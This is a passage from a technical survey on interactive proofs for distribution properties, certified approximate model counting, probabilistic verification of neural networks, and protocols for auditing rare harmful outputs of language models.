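In Chiesa and Gur's public-coin proofs, the verifier sends only random bits that are independent of its samples, so it can draw the samples after the interaction ends. *Coherence in Property Testing* proves a lower bound for such protocols when the verifier has to tell a support of s elements from one of 2s. If the verifier draws t samples and the parties exchange p bits, then t × (p + t) must be at least proportional to s. This holds for any number of rounds, and even for several provers that can't communicate with one another.

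A conversation of p bits contains at most p bits of information about which elements are in the support. On average, t random elements of a support of size s share at most a fraction t/s of this information. With 60 samples and a support of a third of 2⁴⁰ elements, the conversation would need about 6 billion bits before the samples shared an average of one bit with it. The decoy test needs fewer than 5,000 bits because its messages contain the samples.

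A simple protocol matches this lower bound, apart from a logarithmic factor for writing out the elements. The prover lists some elements of the support, and the verifier checks whether any of its samples is on the list. Suppose the list has 32,768 elements and the verifier draws the same number of samples. It expects one match if the support has 2³⁰ elements, and half a match if it has 2³¹. It finds no match 37% of the time with the smaller support and 61% with the larger, so it can distinguish them by repeating the test. The prover only supplies additional samples. It can't fake matches, because every element of the larger support has probability 1/2³¹.

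Chiesa and Gur prove a similar limit for every property of distributions. If testing a property without a prover takes m samples, then in any public-coin proof the number of samples times the number of bits exchanged is at least proportional to m. A property that takes a million samples to test therefore needs on the order of 1,000 samples or 1,000 bits, so public coins can save at most quadratically on the two together. (The verifier can still get by with very few samples if the prover sends a very long message, such as the list of the whole support.)

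If a proof is a single message of p bits, the verifier can draw one batch of samples and try all 2ᵖ possible messages on it, because the samples don't depend on the message. It accepts if any message passes. To keep the overall error small, the error for each message has to be below 2⁻ᵖ, which takes about p times as many samples. This gives a test without a prover, which needs at least m samples. For longer conversations, Chiesa and Gur apply the same idea to the tree of all possible conversations.

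Private coins can give exponential savings. Chiesa and Gur's example is the property that the support never contains two consecutive numbers. The verifier draws a few samples, adds 1 to each with probability 1/2, sends the results to the prover, and asks for the original numbers. If the verifier sends 6 and the support contains 5 but not 6, the original must have been 5. If the support contains both with equal probability, a 6 is equally likely to be an original 6 or a shifted 5, so the prover has to guess. The verifier needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, regardless of N, and the parties exchange about (log N)/ε bits. Without a prover, the verifier needs √N samples, up to logarithmic factors.

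If Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion worked here, it would turn this private-coin proof into an efficient public-coin one, which the lower bound rules out. It fails because the verifier's messages depend on samples as well as coins. If the prover supplied the samples too, it could choose ones that suit it, and the verifier could not check how often D produces them, or whether D produces them at all. This problem doesn't arise when the unknown object is a function whose values the verifier can look up, and Chiesa and Gur report that the conversion works in that case, as Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson had observed.

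### Distributions that are not flat

In *Verifying The Unseen*, Herman and Rothblum (2022) give two-message private-coin proofs for the support size, the entropy and the distance from uniform of any distribution. Their method covers all properties that don't depend on the names of the elements. It uses about √N samples and about √N bits of communication, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the required accuracy. To estimate the support size, they assume that every element in the support has probability at least 1/N. Some of these claims include uniformity as a special case, so no protocol could use substantially fewer samples.

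The prover in effect proves what the histogram of the probabilities is. Herman (2024), in *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties*, describes a later version of these proofs in which the first message is a list of elements, each drawn from D with probability 1/2 and otherwise from the uniform distribution. The prover has to label every element with its probability under D, without knowing which distribution it came from.

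An element with probability 3/N under D is three times as likely to be drawn from D as from the uniform distribution. Three-quarters of the elements labeled 3/N should therefore come from D, and the verifier knows which ones do. If their true probability were only 1/N, half of them would come from D.

This comparison checks only averages. Suppose D is uniform over half of the domain, and the prover labels every element 1/N, as if D were uniform over the whole domain. About half of the labelled elements come from D, as the labels imply. The verifier can detect the lie only from repeats among its samples, which takes on the order of √N samples.

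Herman's own protocol uses public coins, also in two messages, with about N^(2/3) samples and bits. The verifier sends uniformly random elements of the domain, and the prover states the probability of each. The verifier puts elements with similar stated probabilities into groups, then draws fresh samples from D and tests each group in two ways:

- It counts how often the samples hit the group. This shows whether the average probability in the group is right.
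- It draws a second batch of samples and counts triple matches, where the same element appears in the group and in both batches. This gives the average of the squared probabilities.

Both tests are necessary. If the prover claims that every element of a group has probability 1/N, but half of them have 0 and half have 2/N, the average is still 1/N. The average square is 2/N² instead of 1/N², so the verifier finds about twice as many triple matches as it should. With u challenge elements and two batches of u samples, the number of triple matches for a uniform distribution averages u × u² × 1/N² = u³/N². This reaches 1 only when u is N^(2/3). (The verifier estimates the probabilities of very common elements directly, without relying on the prover.)

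For these problems, Chiesa and Gur's bound requires the number of samples times the number of bits to be at least about N. In Herman's protocol, this product is about N^(4/3), and it is not known whether a public-coin proof can achieve a smaller one.

### When the verifier can compare two elements

*Interactive Proofs for Distribution Testing with Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the √N barrier by also letting the verifier name two elements and receive one of them at random, with chances proportional to their probabilities under D.

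For a flat distribution, such comparisons can test whether an element is in the support. The verifier draws one sample x, which must be in the support, and compares it with any other element y. If y is outside the support, every comparison returns x. If y is in the support, each comparison returns y half the time, so ten comparisons all return x with probability 1/1,024.

The verifier can now check whether a claimed support size is too small or too large. If the prover claims a support of at most about √N elements, it sends a list of them. The verifier draws samples to see whether the list leaves anything out, and tests random entries to see whether the prover has padded it. For larger supports, such as a claimed 2³⁰ elements in a domain of 2⁴⁰, the list would be too long, so Biswas and colleagues use two other tests.

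To detect an overstated size, the verifier sends uniformly random elements of the domain and asks the prover for one that lies in the support. If the claim is true, an average of two out of 2,048 random elements are in the support, and the prover can name one about 86% of the time. If the support has only 2²⁶ elements, the average is 1/8 and the prover succeeds at most 12.5% of the time. The verifier checks the answer by comparisons, so the prover can't succeed by naming an element outside the support. The random elements serve the same purpose as the random target in the set lower-bound protocol.

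To catch a prover that understates the support size, the verifier hides one sample from D among uniformly random decoys and asks the prover to identify it. With 256 decoys, an honest prover succeeds about 88% of the time if the support has 2³⁰ elements, because the support usually contains none of the decoys. If the support has 2³⁴ elements, it contains four of the decoys on average, and no prover can identify the sample more than about 25% of the time.

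Repetition makes both tests more reliable. Each uses a constant number of samples and comparisons, and the number of elements sent is roughly the domain size divided by the claimed support size. Choosing between these tests and the list keeps communication to about √N elements.

Comparisons alone do not reveal the size of the support. Any two elements of a flat distribution are equally likely, whether the support has 1,000 elements or a billion. For distributions that are not flat, a cheating prover could misstate all probabilities by the same factor without contradicting any comparison. Biswas and colleagues have the prover name an element for each important level of probability. They use comparisons to find the other elements with similar probabilities and estimate their total share. The two support-size tests then verify the number of these elements, which, together with their total share,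 gives the probability of a single one. Further comparisons extend the result to other elements.

For N = 10¹², the costs of the general methods compare roughly as follows, without constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy:

| Verifier's access to D | Prover | Samples or comparisons | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | None | 4 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Samples | Public coins | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
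| Samples | Private coins | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Samples and comparisons | None | At least 10⁴ | None |
| Samples and comparisons | Private coins | A power of log N | 10⁶ |

The 10⁴ in the fourth row comes from the N^(1/3) lower bound that Biswas and colleagues prove for a version of the support-size problem. The protocol in the last row also needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of log N, while the two sample-only proofs need two messages.

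### Proving that a distribution is far from uniform

The √N-sample barrier applies to the claim that D is uniform, but not to the claim that it is far from uniform. Herman and Rothblum pointed out in 2022 that a single sample gives useful evidence for the second claim. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, argue that the second claim is often the one people care about. Someone who buys a dataset wants to know that it contains some structure, since they could generate uniform noise themselves.

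In their basic protocol, the verifier tosses a secret coin and sends either a sample from D or a uniformly random element of the domain. The prover must say which it received. If d is the total variation distance between D and the uniform distribution, the best possible prover is right with probability (1 + d)/2. When D is itself the uniform distribution, d = 0 and the prover can only guess. Now suppose D is uniform over a quarter of the domain, so that d = 3/4. The prover answers "D" whenever the element is in the support of D. It is then right about every sample from D and about three-quarters of the uniform elements, so it is right with probability 7/8 overall.

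To tell a distance of at least 3/4 from one of at most 1/4, the verifier has to distinguish success rates of 87.5% and 62.5%. By Hoeffding's bound, 148 sequential rounds reduce the chance of error to 1%, regardless of N.

The same paper gives a statistical zero-knowledge version for an honest verifier. Plain repetition doesn't provide one, because the simulator would have to reproduce the prover's mistakes, and their frequency depends on d, which the simulator isn't given. Canonne and colleagues first transform the two distributions into a new pair that is almost disjoint if D is far from uniform and almost identical if D is close. When the pair is almost disjoint, an honest prover rarely makes a mistake, so the simulator can use the verifier's coin as the prover's answer. The transformation works if the square of the larger distance exceeds the smaller distance, as it does for 3/4 and 1/4,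 since 9/16 is more than 1/4. The number of samples is still constant.

The method extends to claims that D is far from every distribution in some class, if a few samples are enough to learn distributions in that class. One example is the class of distributions whose probabilities never increase along the domain. In another version, two provers who each know only their own distribution show that the two distributions differ.

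The contrast with uniformity also affects how much an honest prover needs to know. Canonne and colleagues report that Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum independently found proofs of farness in which the prover also has only samples, too few to learn D, and the verifier has too few to test the claim alone. Herman and Rothblum show in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* that no such proofs exist for several natural properties, including uniformity over some subset of the domain.

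### Hiding the samples from the prover

In the decoy test, the prover sees all the verifier's samples, although it can't tell which of the elements they are. This is a problem if the samples are, say, medical records. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, study verifiers that protect their samples by differential privacy. Under this condition, adding or removing one sample changes the probability of any set of possible conversations by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount δ. (This ε measures privacy, not distance.)

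Their main result is that strong privacy removes the advantage of private coins in proofs with one message from each party. Let t be the number of samples. If ε is at most about 1/√t and δ at most about 1/t^(5/2), any such private-coin proof has a public-coin version with essentially the same privacy, the same number of samples and the same communication, up to constant factors.

The proof uses a 2023 theorem by Mark Bun and others that links privacy to replicability. If the verifier's message is this private, we can change how it is computed so that two verifiers with the same random string will usually send the same message, even if they have different samples from D. The verifier can therefore publish the random string and send nothing else. The prover knows D, so it works out which message the verifier would probably have sent and replies to that.

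The public-coin lower bounds then also apply to these private proofs. If a proof shows with strong privacy that a flat distribution has a support of s elements rather than 2s, the number of samples times the sum of samples and bits must again be at least proportional to s. The decoy test needs few samples and bits only because its message depends heavily on the particular samples the verifier has drawn.

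With 10,000 samples, 1/√t is 0.01, so each sample may change the probability of a conversation by only about 1%. If the verifier randomises each sample separately before sending it, the conversion to public coins also works with weaker privacy, at an ε of about 1/√(log t), or 0.33 for 10,000 samples. Private coins save samples and communication again when ε is on the order of log t. But at ε = log t, a single sample can change the probability of a conversation by a factor of t, here 10,000, which is very little protection.

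## Checkable upper counts from exhaustive search, 2019 to 2026

If a formula defines the set, a prover can show that the set is small without using a secret sample. The prover searches all the possibilities and writes down why there are no further elements. The proof may be far too long to be useful, but for many formulas that arise in practice it is short enough to check.

### Counting one cell

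ApproxMC, the leading program for approximate counting, works much like Stockmeyer's algorithm, with a satisfiability solver in place of the NP oracle. The solver searches until it finds a satisfying assignment or has ruled out every assignment. ApproxMC adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint fixes whether the number of true variables in a random subset is even or odd, which sets one output bit of a random-matrix hash function. Together, m constraints divide the solutions into 2ᵐ cells of roughly equal size and leave only the solutions in one random cell. Once the cell is small enough, the solver lists its solutions, and ApproxMC multiplies their number by 2ᵐ to estimate the total.

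*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula about two pigeons, A and B, and five holes. The variable aᵢ is true if A occupies hole i, and bᵢ is true if B does. Each pigeon must occupy at least one hole and may occupy several, but they can't share a hole. Each hole is therefore empty, occupied by A or occupied by B, which gives 3⁵ = 243 arrangements. In 63 of them at least one pigeon has no hole, so the formula has 180 solutions.

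Suppose a cell counts as small if it has fewer than 73 solutions. The first constraint requires an even number of true variables among a₁, a₂ and b₃, which leaves 95 solutions, too many for a small cell. If the second constraint requires an even number among b₁, a₄ and b₅, 50 solutions remain, and the estimate is 4 × 50 = 200. Other coin tosses would have made one or both constraints require an odd number, giving cells with 45, 45 and 40 solutions and estimates of 180, 180 and 160.

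With the usual settings, ApproxMC's answer is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. The program runs nine rounds with fresh constraints and takes the median estimate. Each round's estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.8 with probability at most 36%. The median can be off by that much only if at least five of the estimates are, which happens with probability at most 19%. Current counters still work this way, according to *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026), though some use shorter constraints and accept a weaker guarantee.

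### A list and a proof that it is complete

Anyone can check that the 50 listed solutions satisfy the formula and both constraints, which shows that the cell has at least 50 elements. But a faulty or dishonest solver might list only 30 and reduce the estimate to 120. To show that the list is complete, the solver adds a clause to the formula to exclude each of the 50 solutions, then proves that the result is unsatisfiable.

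A proof of unsatisfiability is a list of clauses that ends with a contradiction. Each new clause must follow from earlier ones. To check the clause "x or y", the checker assumes that x and y are both false. It then goes through the earlier clauses that the proof names, so it never has to search. If all but one of the conditions in a clause are already false, the last one must be true. If the checker reaches a clause whose conditions are all false, x and y cannot both be false, so "x or y" follows.

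Parity constraints need a different kind of proof step, one that adds constraints together. Suppose a formula contains "x or y" and "not x or not y", requires z to be false, and has a parity constraint that makes x + y + z even. The two clauses together mean that x + y is odd. Adding this to the parity constraint shows that z must be true, which contradicts the requirement that z be false. Without such additions, a solver has to translate a parity constraint on k variables into 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses or break it up with extra variables. Tan and colleagues found that proofs with parity steps were 30 times shorter on average, and in one case 8,251 times shorter.

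The proofs can still become extremely long. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with clause steps alone, any proof that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes, with one pigeon per hole, has exponentially many steps. Other kinds of steps shorten proofs for some formulas, but no format can keep all proofs short unless NP equals coNP.

### Certifying a randomised run

To trust ApproxMC's answer, a user has to trust both the mathematics behind the algorithm and the program that ran it. Tan and colleagues verified the mathematics in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. They proved that the answer is within the chosen factor with the chosen probability. They found that one bound in the original paper proof needed an extra condition, which the usual settings satisfy.

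The program must log the following for each of the nine rounds:

- the number m of constraints it used
- at least 73 different solutions that satisfy the first m − 1 constraints, to show that m − 1 were too few
- all the solutions that satisfy m constraints

The checker tests every listed solution, then has the solver produce a proof that the last list is complete. A separate program, verified down to its machine code, checks this proof. ApproxMC may try many values of m before it finds the right one, but only the final value matters for the check, so each run needs just nine proofs of unsatisfiability, however many variables the formula has.

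The counter and the checker derive the constraints from the same random bits, which come from a source that the user trusts. For given bits, only one value of m and one cell size can pass the checks, so a dishonest counter gains nothing from seeing the bits. The counter must not choose them, however, because it could then try new ones until the estimate came out too low. The chance that the checker accepts a count outside the allowed range is at most 20%, whatever program wrote the log. The method gives a public-coin proof that a set is small, except that the proof can be of any length.

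Tan and colleagues tested 1,896 formulas, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory each for counting and checking. The counter finished 1,211 formulas without writing a log and 1,202 when writing one. The checker certified 1,018 of the 1,202, or 84.7%, and ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on 46. For the certified formulas, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting on average. When the checker used one of three earlier methods of checking unsatisfiability instead, it certified between 527 and 623 formulas. The project also uncovered an error in how the solver handled parity constraints and a slight bias in ApproxMC's random bits.

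### Binarised neural networks

If we know a neural network's weights, we can write "the network gives an unsafe output on input x" as a formula and count its solutions. This is easiest for binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron outputs one bit. Each neuron then tests whether at least k conditions in a given list hold.

In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues trained 84 such networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters each. Some classify handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, and others predict income from 66 binary features. The translation into clauses adds auxiliary variables, so Baluta and colleagues counted only distinct settings of the input variables. Using ApproxMC, they answered 1,025 of 1,056 counting questions within 24 hours each.

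One question is how often small changes to an image change a network's answer. The most accurate network classifies 88% of test images correctly. On average, its answer changes for about 664 of the 5,051 images that differ from a given one in at most two pixels, or 13%. For changes to exactly five pixels, the estimate rises to 39%, although 17 of the 30 counts timed out. A less accurate network was more stable, with an estimate of 22% for five-pixel changes.

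These answers came without certificates. The certified counter of 2024 could not easily supply certificates because each neuron becomes many clauses with many auxiliary variables, and the log has to record the value of every variable in every listed solution. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, therefore gave the solver and the proof checker rules for whole neurons. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of three conditions hold. If the output is 0 and one condition holds, the other two must fail.

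On 960 questions from Baluta and colleagues' robustness benchmark, the share of fully certified answers rose from 4% (41 questions) to 86% (827). On questions that both versions could certify, the new version was 218 times faster on average. The time limits for counting and checking were again 5,000 seconds each.

### Networks with real-valued weights

Most networks have weights and inputs that can take many values. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting such a network's unsafe inputs, at a fixed numerical precision, is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, and no harder. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that counting a network's zeros is #P-complete even with three neurons per layer.

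Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses a verification program to check whether a region of inputs contains any unsafe point and whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took three to four hours with two inputs and did not finish in 24 hours with five.

Their approximate method tosses a coin at each cut to decide which side to keep, and stops when the remaining region is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it multiplies the number of unsafe points in that region by 2ˢ. Every unsafe point remains with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts are badly placed.

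To get a reliable lower bound, the method multiplies each estimate by 2^(−0.02), which reduces it by 1.4%. By Markov's inequality, a reduced estimate is still too high with probability at most 2^(−0.02), or 98.6%, so one round gives almost no confidence. The method therefore runs 350 independent rounds and takes the smallest reduced estimate as the lower bound. This bound is too high only if all 350 reduced estimates are too high, which has probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%.

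For an upper bound on unsafe inputs, Marzari and colleagues run the method on the safe inputs and subtract the result from the total. This works only for bounds of a few percent or more, because the 1.4% reduction makes the upper bound average at least 1.4% even if the network has no unsafe inputs. A smaller reduction would need proportionally more rounds.

The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For one network, the method took four hours to show that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs violate a safety rule.

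*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets probability intervals for ACAS Xu in minutes, with no random sampling error. The method divides the input space into boxes and computes bounds on the network's output over each box. It adds a box's probability to the safe total if the bounds show that the whole box is safe, and treats everything else as possibly unsafe. It uses test points to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. In the best case, it took 47 seconds to show that an input from a given normal distribution is unsafe with probability at most 1.53%.

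The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For a rocket-landing network with nine inputs, the intervals were 8 to 65 percentage points wide. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends a related method to image networks and to attacks that cover part of an image with a sticker.

For larger networks, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits cases by neuron instead of by input. The networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix whether a neuron's input is positive, the neuron becomes a linear function, and the bounds on the final output get tighter. Each question is whether a network keeps its answer with probability at least 95% when small random noise changes one image. The largest networks have ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about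 12.6 million weights for colour images. For networks of this size, the method answered every question about colour images within 120 seconds, but only 57% of those about handwritten digits. It estimates the probability of each case by sampling, so its answers are statistical too, almost always with confidence above 99.99%.

| Method | Largest network tested | Time per question | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
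| Baluta and colleagues | 51,410 parameters, mostly one bit each | Up to 24 hours | Within a factor of 1.8, with 80% confidence |
| Yang and colleagues | Binarised networks from the same benchmark | Up to 5,000 seconds, plus checking | The same, with a checkable certificate |
| Marzari and colleagues | About 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | About 4 hours | Interval 2.4 to 4.6 points wide, with 99% confidence |
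| Li and colleagues | About 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | 47 to 386 seconds | Certain interval, 1.5 to 7.6 points wide |
| Wang and Tsiotras | About 12.6 million weights, 3,072 inputs | Up to 120 seconds | Yes or no to "at least 95%" near one image |

The methods for real-valued networks have mostly established bounds of a few percent, which random testing can do with less computation. If at least 5% of inputs were unsafe, 90 random inputs would all be safe less than 1% of the time. The hashing methods are more useful for rare failures because they estimate the share of unsafe inputs to within a factor, rather than to within a number of percentage points. Baluta and colleagues found that the running time hardly depended on the share of inputs that had the property.

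Only the binarised networks have certificates that an independent, formally verified program can check. Yang and colleagues report that no fully verified proof checker existed for conventional networks as of 2025, and that verification tools had repeatedly given wrong answers in competitions.

The largest language models with published weights have around a trillion parameters, about 80,000 times as many as Wang and Tsiotras's largest network and 20 million times as many as the largest of the binarised networks. Baluta and colleagues' largest formulas have 3.5 million variables, or about 70 per parameter. At that rate, encoding one pass through a trillion-parameter model would take about 70 trillion variables even if every weight were a single bit, and the model makes a separate pass for each token (word or part of a word) it writes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software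 Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge even for verifiers that only have to decide whether any unsafe input exists, not count how many there are.

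## What the asymmetry means for a model's bad outputs

Nobody can yet produce such certificates for a large language model, so an auditor has to run the model and judge its outputs. Rare failures are hard to count this way, but they matter because people use these models so often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that produces a harmful output once in a million queries will do so about once a day if it gets a million queries a day. They also put 313 harmful questions to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when the most likely token was chosen at every step, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per question.

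Suppose a model's owner claims to an auditor that at most one run in a million gives a bad output. The owner is the prover and the auditor is the verifier.

### One in a million or two in a million

Suppose a 40-bit seed determines the prompt and every random choice the model makes, and a deterministic automatic judge decides whether the output is bad. The bad-output set, which consists of the seeds that lead to a bad output, has about 1.1 million elements if the rate of bad outputs is one in a million, and 2.2 million if the rate is two in a million. The auditor can test whether a seed belongs to the set by running the model and the judge once.

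An auditor can check a proof that this set is large with few runs of the model. The prover could be anyone who wants to show that the model is worse than its owner claims. For K = 2.2 million, the set lower-bound protocol uses 23-bit targets. A challenge succeeds with probability at least 0.228 if the rate is two in a million, and at most 0.131 if it is one in a million, so 985 challenges reduce the chance of error to 1%. The auditor accepts if at least 177 challenges get a valid reply. It can stop at the 177th valid reply or at the first invalid one, so it runs the model at most 177 times. The prover's work is also feasible. About 131,000 seeds hash to each target, and the prover can list them by solving linear equations. Testing all of them for every challenge takes 129 million runs of the model.

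Proving that the set is small requires far more runs from the auditor. Even with the best possible prover, the earlier bound on membership queries means the auditor needs at least 333,000 runs to keep both errors below 1/3, and at least 980,000 to keep them below 1%. Testing random seeds without a prover takes about 1.2 million runs for errors of 1/3 and 35 million for errors of 1%.

An owner that has run the model on every seed can reduce the auditor's 35 million runs to 4.6 million. The owner sends a list of all the bad seeds, here at most 1.1 million, as in Chiesa and Gur's proof that a support is small. The auditor then tests random seeds, looking for a bad one that is not on the list. If the true rate is two in a million, at least one seed in a million is bad and unlisted, and 4.6 million random seeds have a 1% chance of missing all of them. The auditor still needs about 26,000 times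 as many runs as for the opposite claim.

### Bad seeds and bad outputs

The number of bad seeds determines the probability of a bad output. The number of *different* bad outputs is a poor measure of that risk, because a million bad seeds might all produce the same sentence or each produce a different one.

The number of different bad outputs can also be enormous for a model that almost never produces one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that the small language model GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. Each has a positive probability unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. Safety training can make all the bad ones a thousand times rarer without making any of them impossible.

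### Proving that the good set is large

The owner cannot avoid the difficulty by using the lower-bound protocol to prove that the set of good seeds is large. The protocol needs the set's sizes in the two cases to differ by a factor of 2, but the good set contains 99.9999% of all seeds in one case and 99.9998% in the other. These sizes differ by a factor of only about 1 + p, where p is one in a million.

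Taking products of the good set widens the gap, but widening it to a factor of 2 takes about 0.69/p copies, or 693,000. For each challenge, the owner would have to send a list of 693,000 good seeds, and the auditor would have to run the model on all of them. One bad seed makes the list invalid, and checking only a tenth of the list would miss that seed 90% of the time.

A list of 693,000 random seeds contains no bad seed with probability 1/2 if the rate of bad seeds is one in a million, and 1/4 if it is two in a million. The auditor doesn't need the owner's help here, because it can draw such lists itself, which is ordinary random testing.

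Subtracting a lower bound on the good set from the known total doesn't give a useful upper bound on the bad set either. A 5% slack in the lower bound would allow bad outputs at 50,000 times the claimed rate.

### A bad output that the owner does not know

Fortnow's protocol could prove that the bad set is small if the auditor had a uniformly random bad seed that the owner didn't know. The auditor can find one by testing random seeds in private, but this takes a million runs on average if the owner's claim is true.

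By then the auditor no longer needs the protocol. With one secret seed and a 22-bit hash value as the hint, an honest owner passes at least 87% of the time when the rate is one in a million, and a cheating owner passes at most 12.5% of the time when the rate is about 30 in a million. The auditor can do better by running 150,000 random seeds and accepting if none is bad, which happens 86% of the time at the lower rate and 1% at the higher one.

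To distinguish a rate of one in a million from two in a million, the auditor would need pairs of secret seeds. About 126 rounds reduce the chance of error to 1%, but finding the 252 seeds takes around 250 million runs, seven times as many as simple random testing needs.

The honest owner also has to find the auditor's seed from the hint. With a single secret seed this is manageable, because only 262,144 seeds match a 22-bit hint. With pairs, the owner needs a list of nearly all the bad seeds, which takes 1.1 trillion runs to compile.

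An auditor with access to the model's internals can find bad outputs faster. Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more likely, then weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This technique, importance sampling, lets them estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs. Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method is on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training of the altered model. They tested it on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original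 model and shifts effort towards partial outputs that seem likely to lead to a failure, judging by their internal representations.

None of these methods gives the auditor a uniform secret sample. Angell and colleagues call exact sampling from the harmful outputs "generally intractable". With a biased sample, Fortnow's protocol would bound only the number of bad outputs that the altered model produces easily.

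Importance sampling has the same weakness when the auditor uses it alone. Suppose the true rate is two in a million, and the altered model produces half of the bad outputs often but the other half only once in a million runs, as the original model does. With 1,000 samples, the auditor will miss the second half 99.9% of the time and estimate a rate of about one in a million. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. In the extreme case, the auditor finds no bad outputs at all. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest events, so their estimates are zero.

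These estimates are better evidence that failures are common than that they are rare. The estimates are never negative and their average equals the true rate, so by Markov's inequality an estimate exceeds ten times the true rate at most 10% of the time. No similar bound limits how often an estimate falls far below the true rate.

### Letting the owner do most of the testing

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study how much of the testing an auditor can hand over to a model's untrusted owner. The owner claims that a certain share of inputs leads to a certain kind of output. Many evaluations, including accuracy and the rate of harmful answers, can be stated as one such claim. Calibration and fairness between groups require several.

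The auditor should accept if the claimed share is within ε_c of the true one, and reject if it is off by more than ε_f. The tolerance g is ε_f − ε_c. An honest owner may be unable to test every input, so the protocols limit the owner's work too.

For example, suppose the owner claims that 30% of a model's answers contain a mistake. The auditor wants to accept the claim if it is exactly right and reject it if it is off by more than one percentage point, so g is 1%.

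1. A public lottery draw determines 424,000 random seeds. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports a verdict for each.
2. The auditor rejects if the share of reported mistakes is more than half a point away from 30%.
3. The auditor picks 1,840 of the seeds at random, runs the model on them and rejects if any verdict is false.

The sample is large enough that, with 99% probability, its true share of mistakes is within a quarter of a percentage point of the share over all seeds. In that case, if the claim is off by more than one point, the owner must falsify at least 0.25% of its verdicts to pass the second step. The 1,840 checks have a 1% chance of missing every false verdict. Without the owner's help, the auditor would need about 106,000 runs by Hoeffding's bound.

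Couteau and colleagues use this kind of spot check as a baseline. Their own protocol needs about as many evaluations but less communication, because the owner sends totals for parts of the sample instead of every verdict. The costs depend on how the auditor gets its inputs. With black-box access, it can only collect fresh inputs, such as conversations with real users. With chosen-seed access, it can run a program that generates an input from any seed it chooses, as in the audit with 2⁴⁰ seeds. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

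| | Inputs the auditor needs | Auditor's evaluations | Owner's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No owner | 1/g² | 1/g² | None |
| Black-box access | 1/g² | 1/g | 1/g² |
| Chosen seeds | 1/g | 1/g | 1/g² |

Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, no protocol can do substantially better. The auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations, and the two parties together need on the order of 1/g². With black-box access, the auditor must also collect on the order of 1/g² inputs itself, no matter how long the conversation is, because a dishonest owner can again imitate an honest one.

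If the seeds are public, the owner can evaluate the sample once and any number of auditors can check it, each with its own secret choice of seeds. Covering 100 criteria instead of one increases the required sample only from 424,000 to about 792,000.

### Why rare failures benefit less

The lower bound on the number of fresh inputs holds only if the rates are not too close to 0 or 1. Couteau and colleagues give the example of an owner who claims a rate of exactly zero. An auditor can run random inputs and reject at the first bad output. About 4.6/g runs limit the chance of accepting a rate above g to 1%, so even without the owner's help, the number of runs is proportional to 1/g.

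More generally, if the claimed rate is p, an auditor working alone needs on the order of p/g² runs, because the number of bad outputs in a sample varies less when they are rare. With the owner's help, it needs on the order of 1/g runs, which is fewer by a factor of roughly p/g. In the example with 30% mistakes, this factor is 30. If the auditor has to distinguish a rate of one in a million from two in a million, p and g are both one in a million, so the owner's help reduces the number of runs by only a constant factor.

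With the numbers from the example, the auditor would make 18 million spot checks, and the owner would have to evaluate a sample of 42 trillion seeds, 39 times as many as there are. The owner would do better to run the model on every seed once and send the list of bad ones. The auditor would then need to check only that no unlisted seed is bad. That is a claim of rate zero, so checking it takes the 4.6 million runs calculated above.

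The owner's help is more valuable when the auditor wants a precise figure for a rare failure. To distinguish a failure rate of 1.00 in a million from 1.01 in a million, the auditor needs about 100 times fewer runs with the owner's help, but still more than 100 million.

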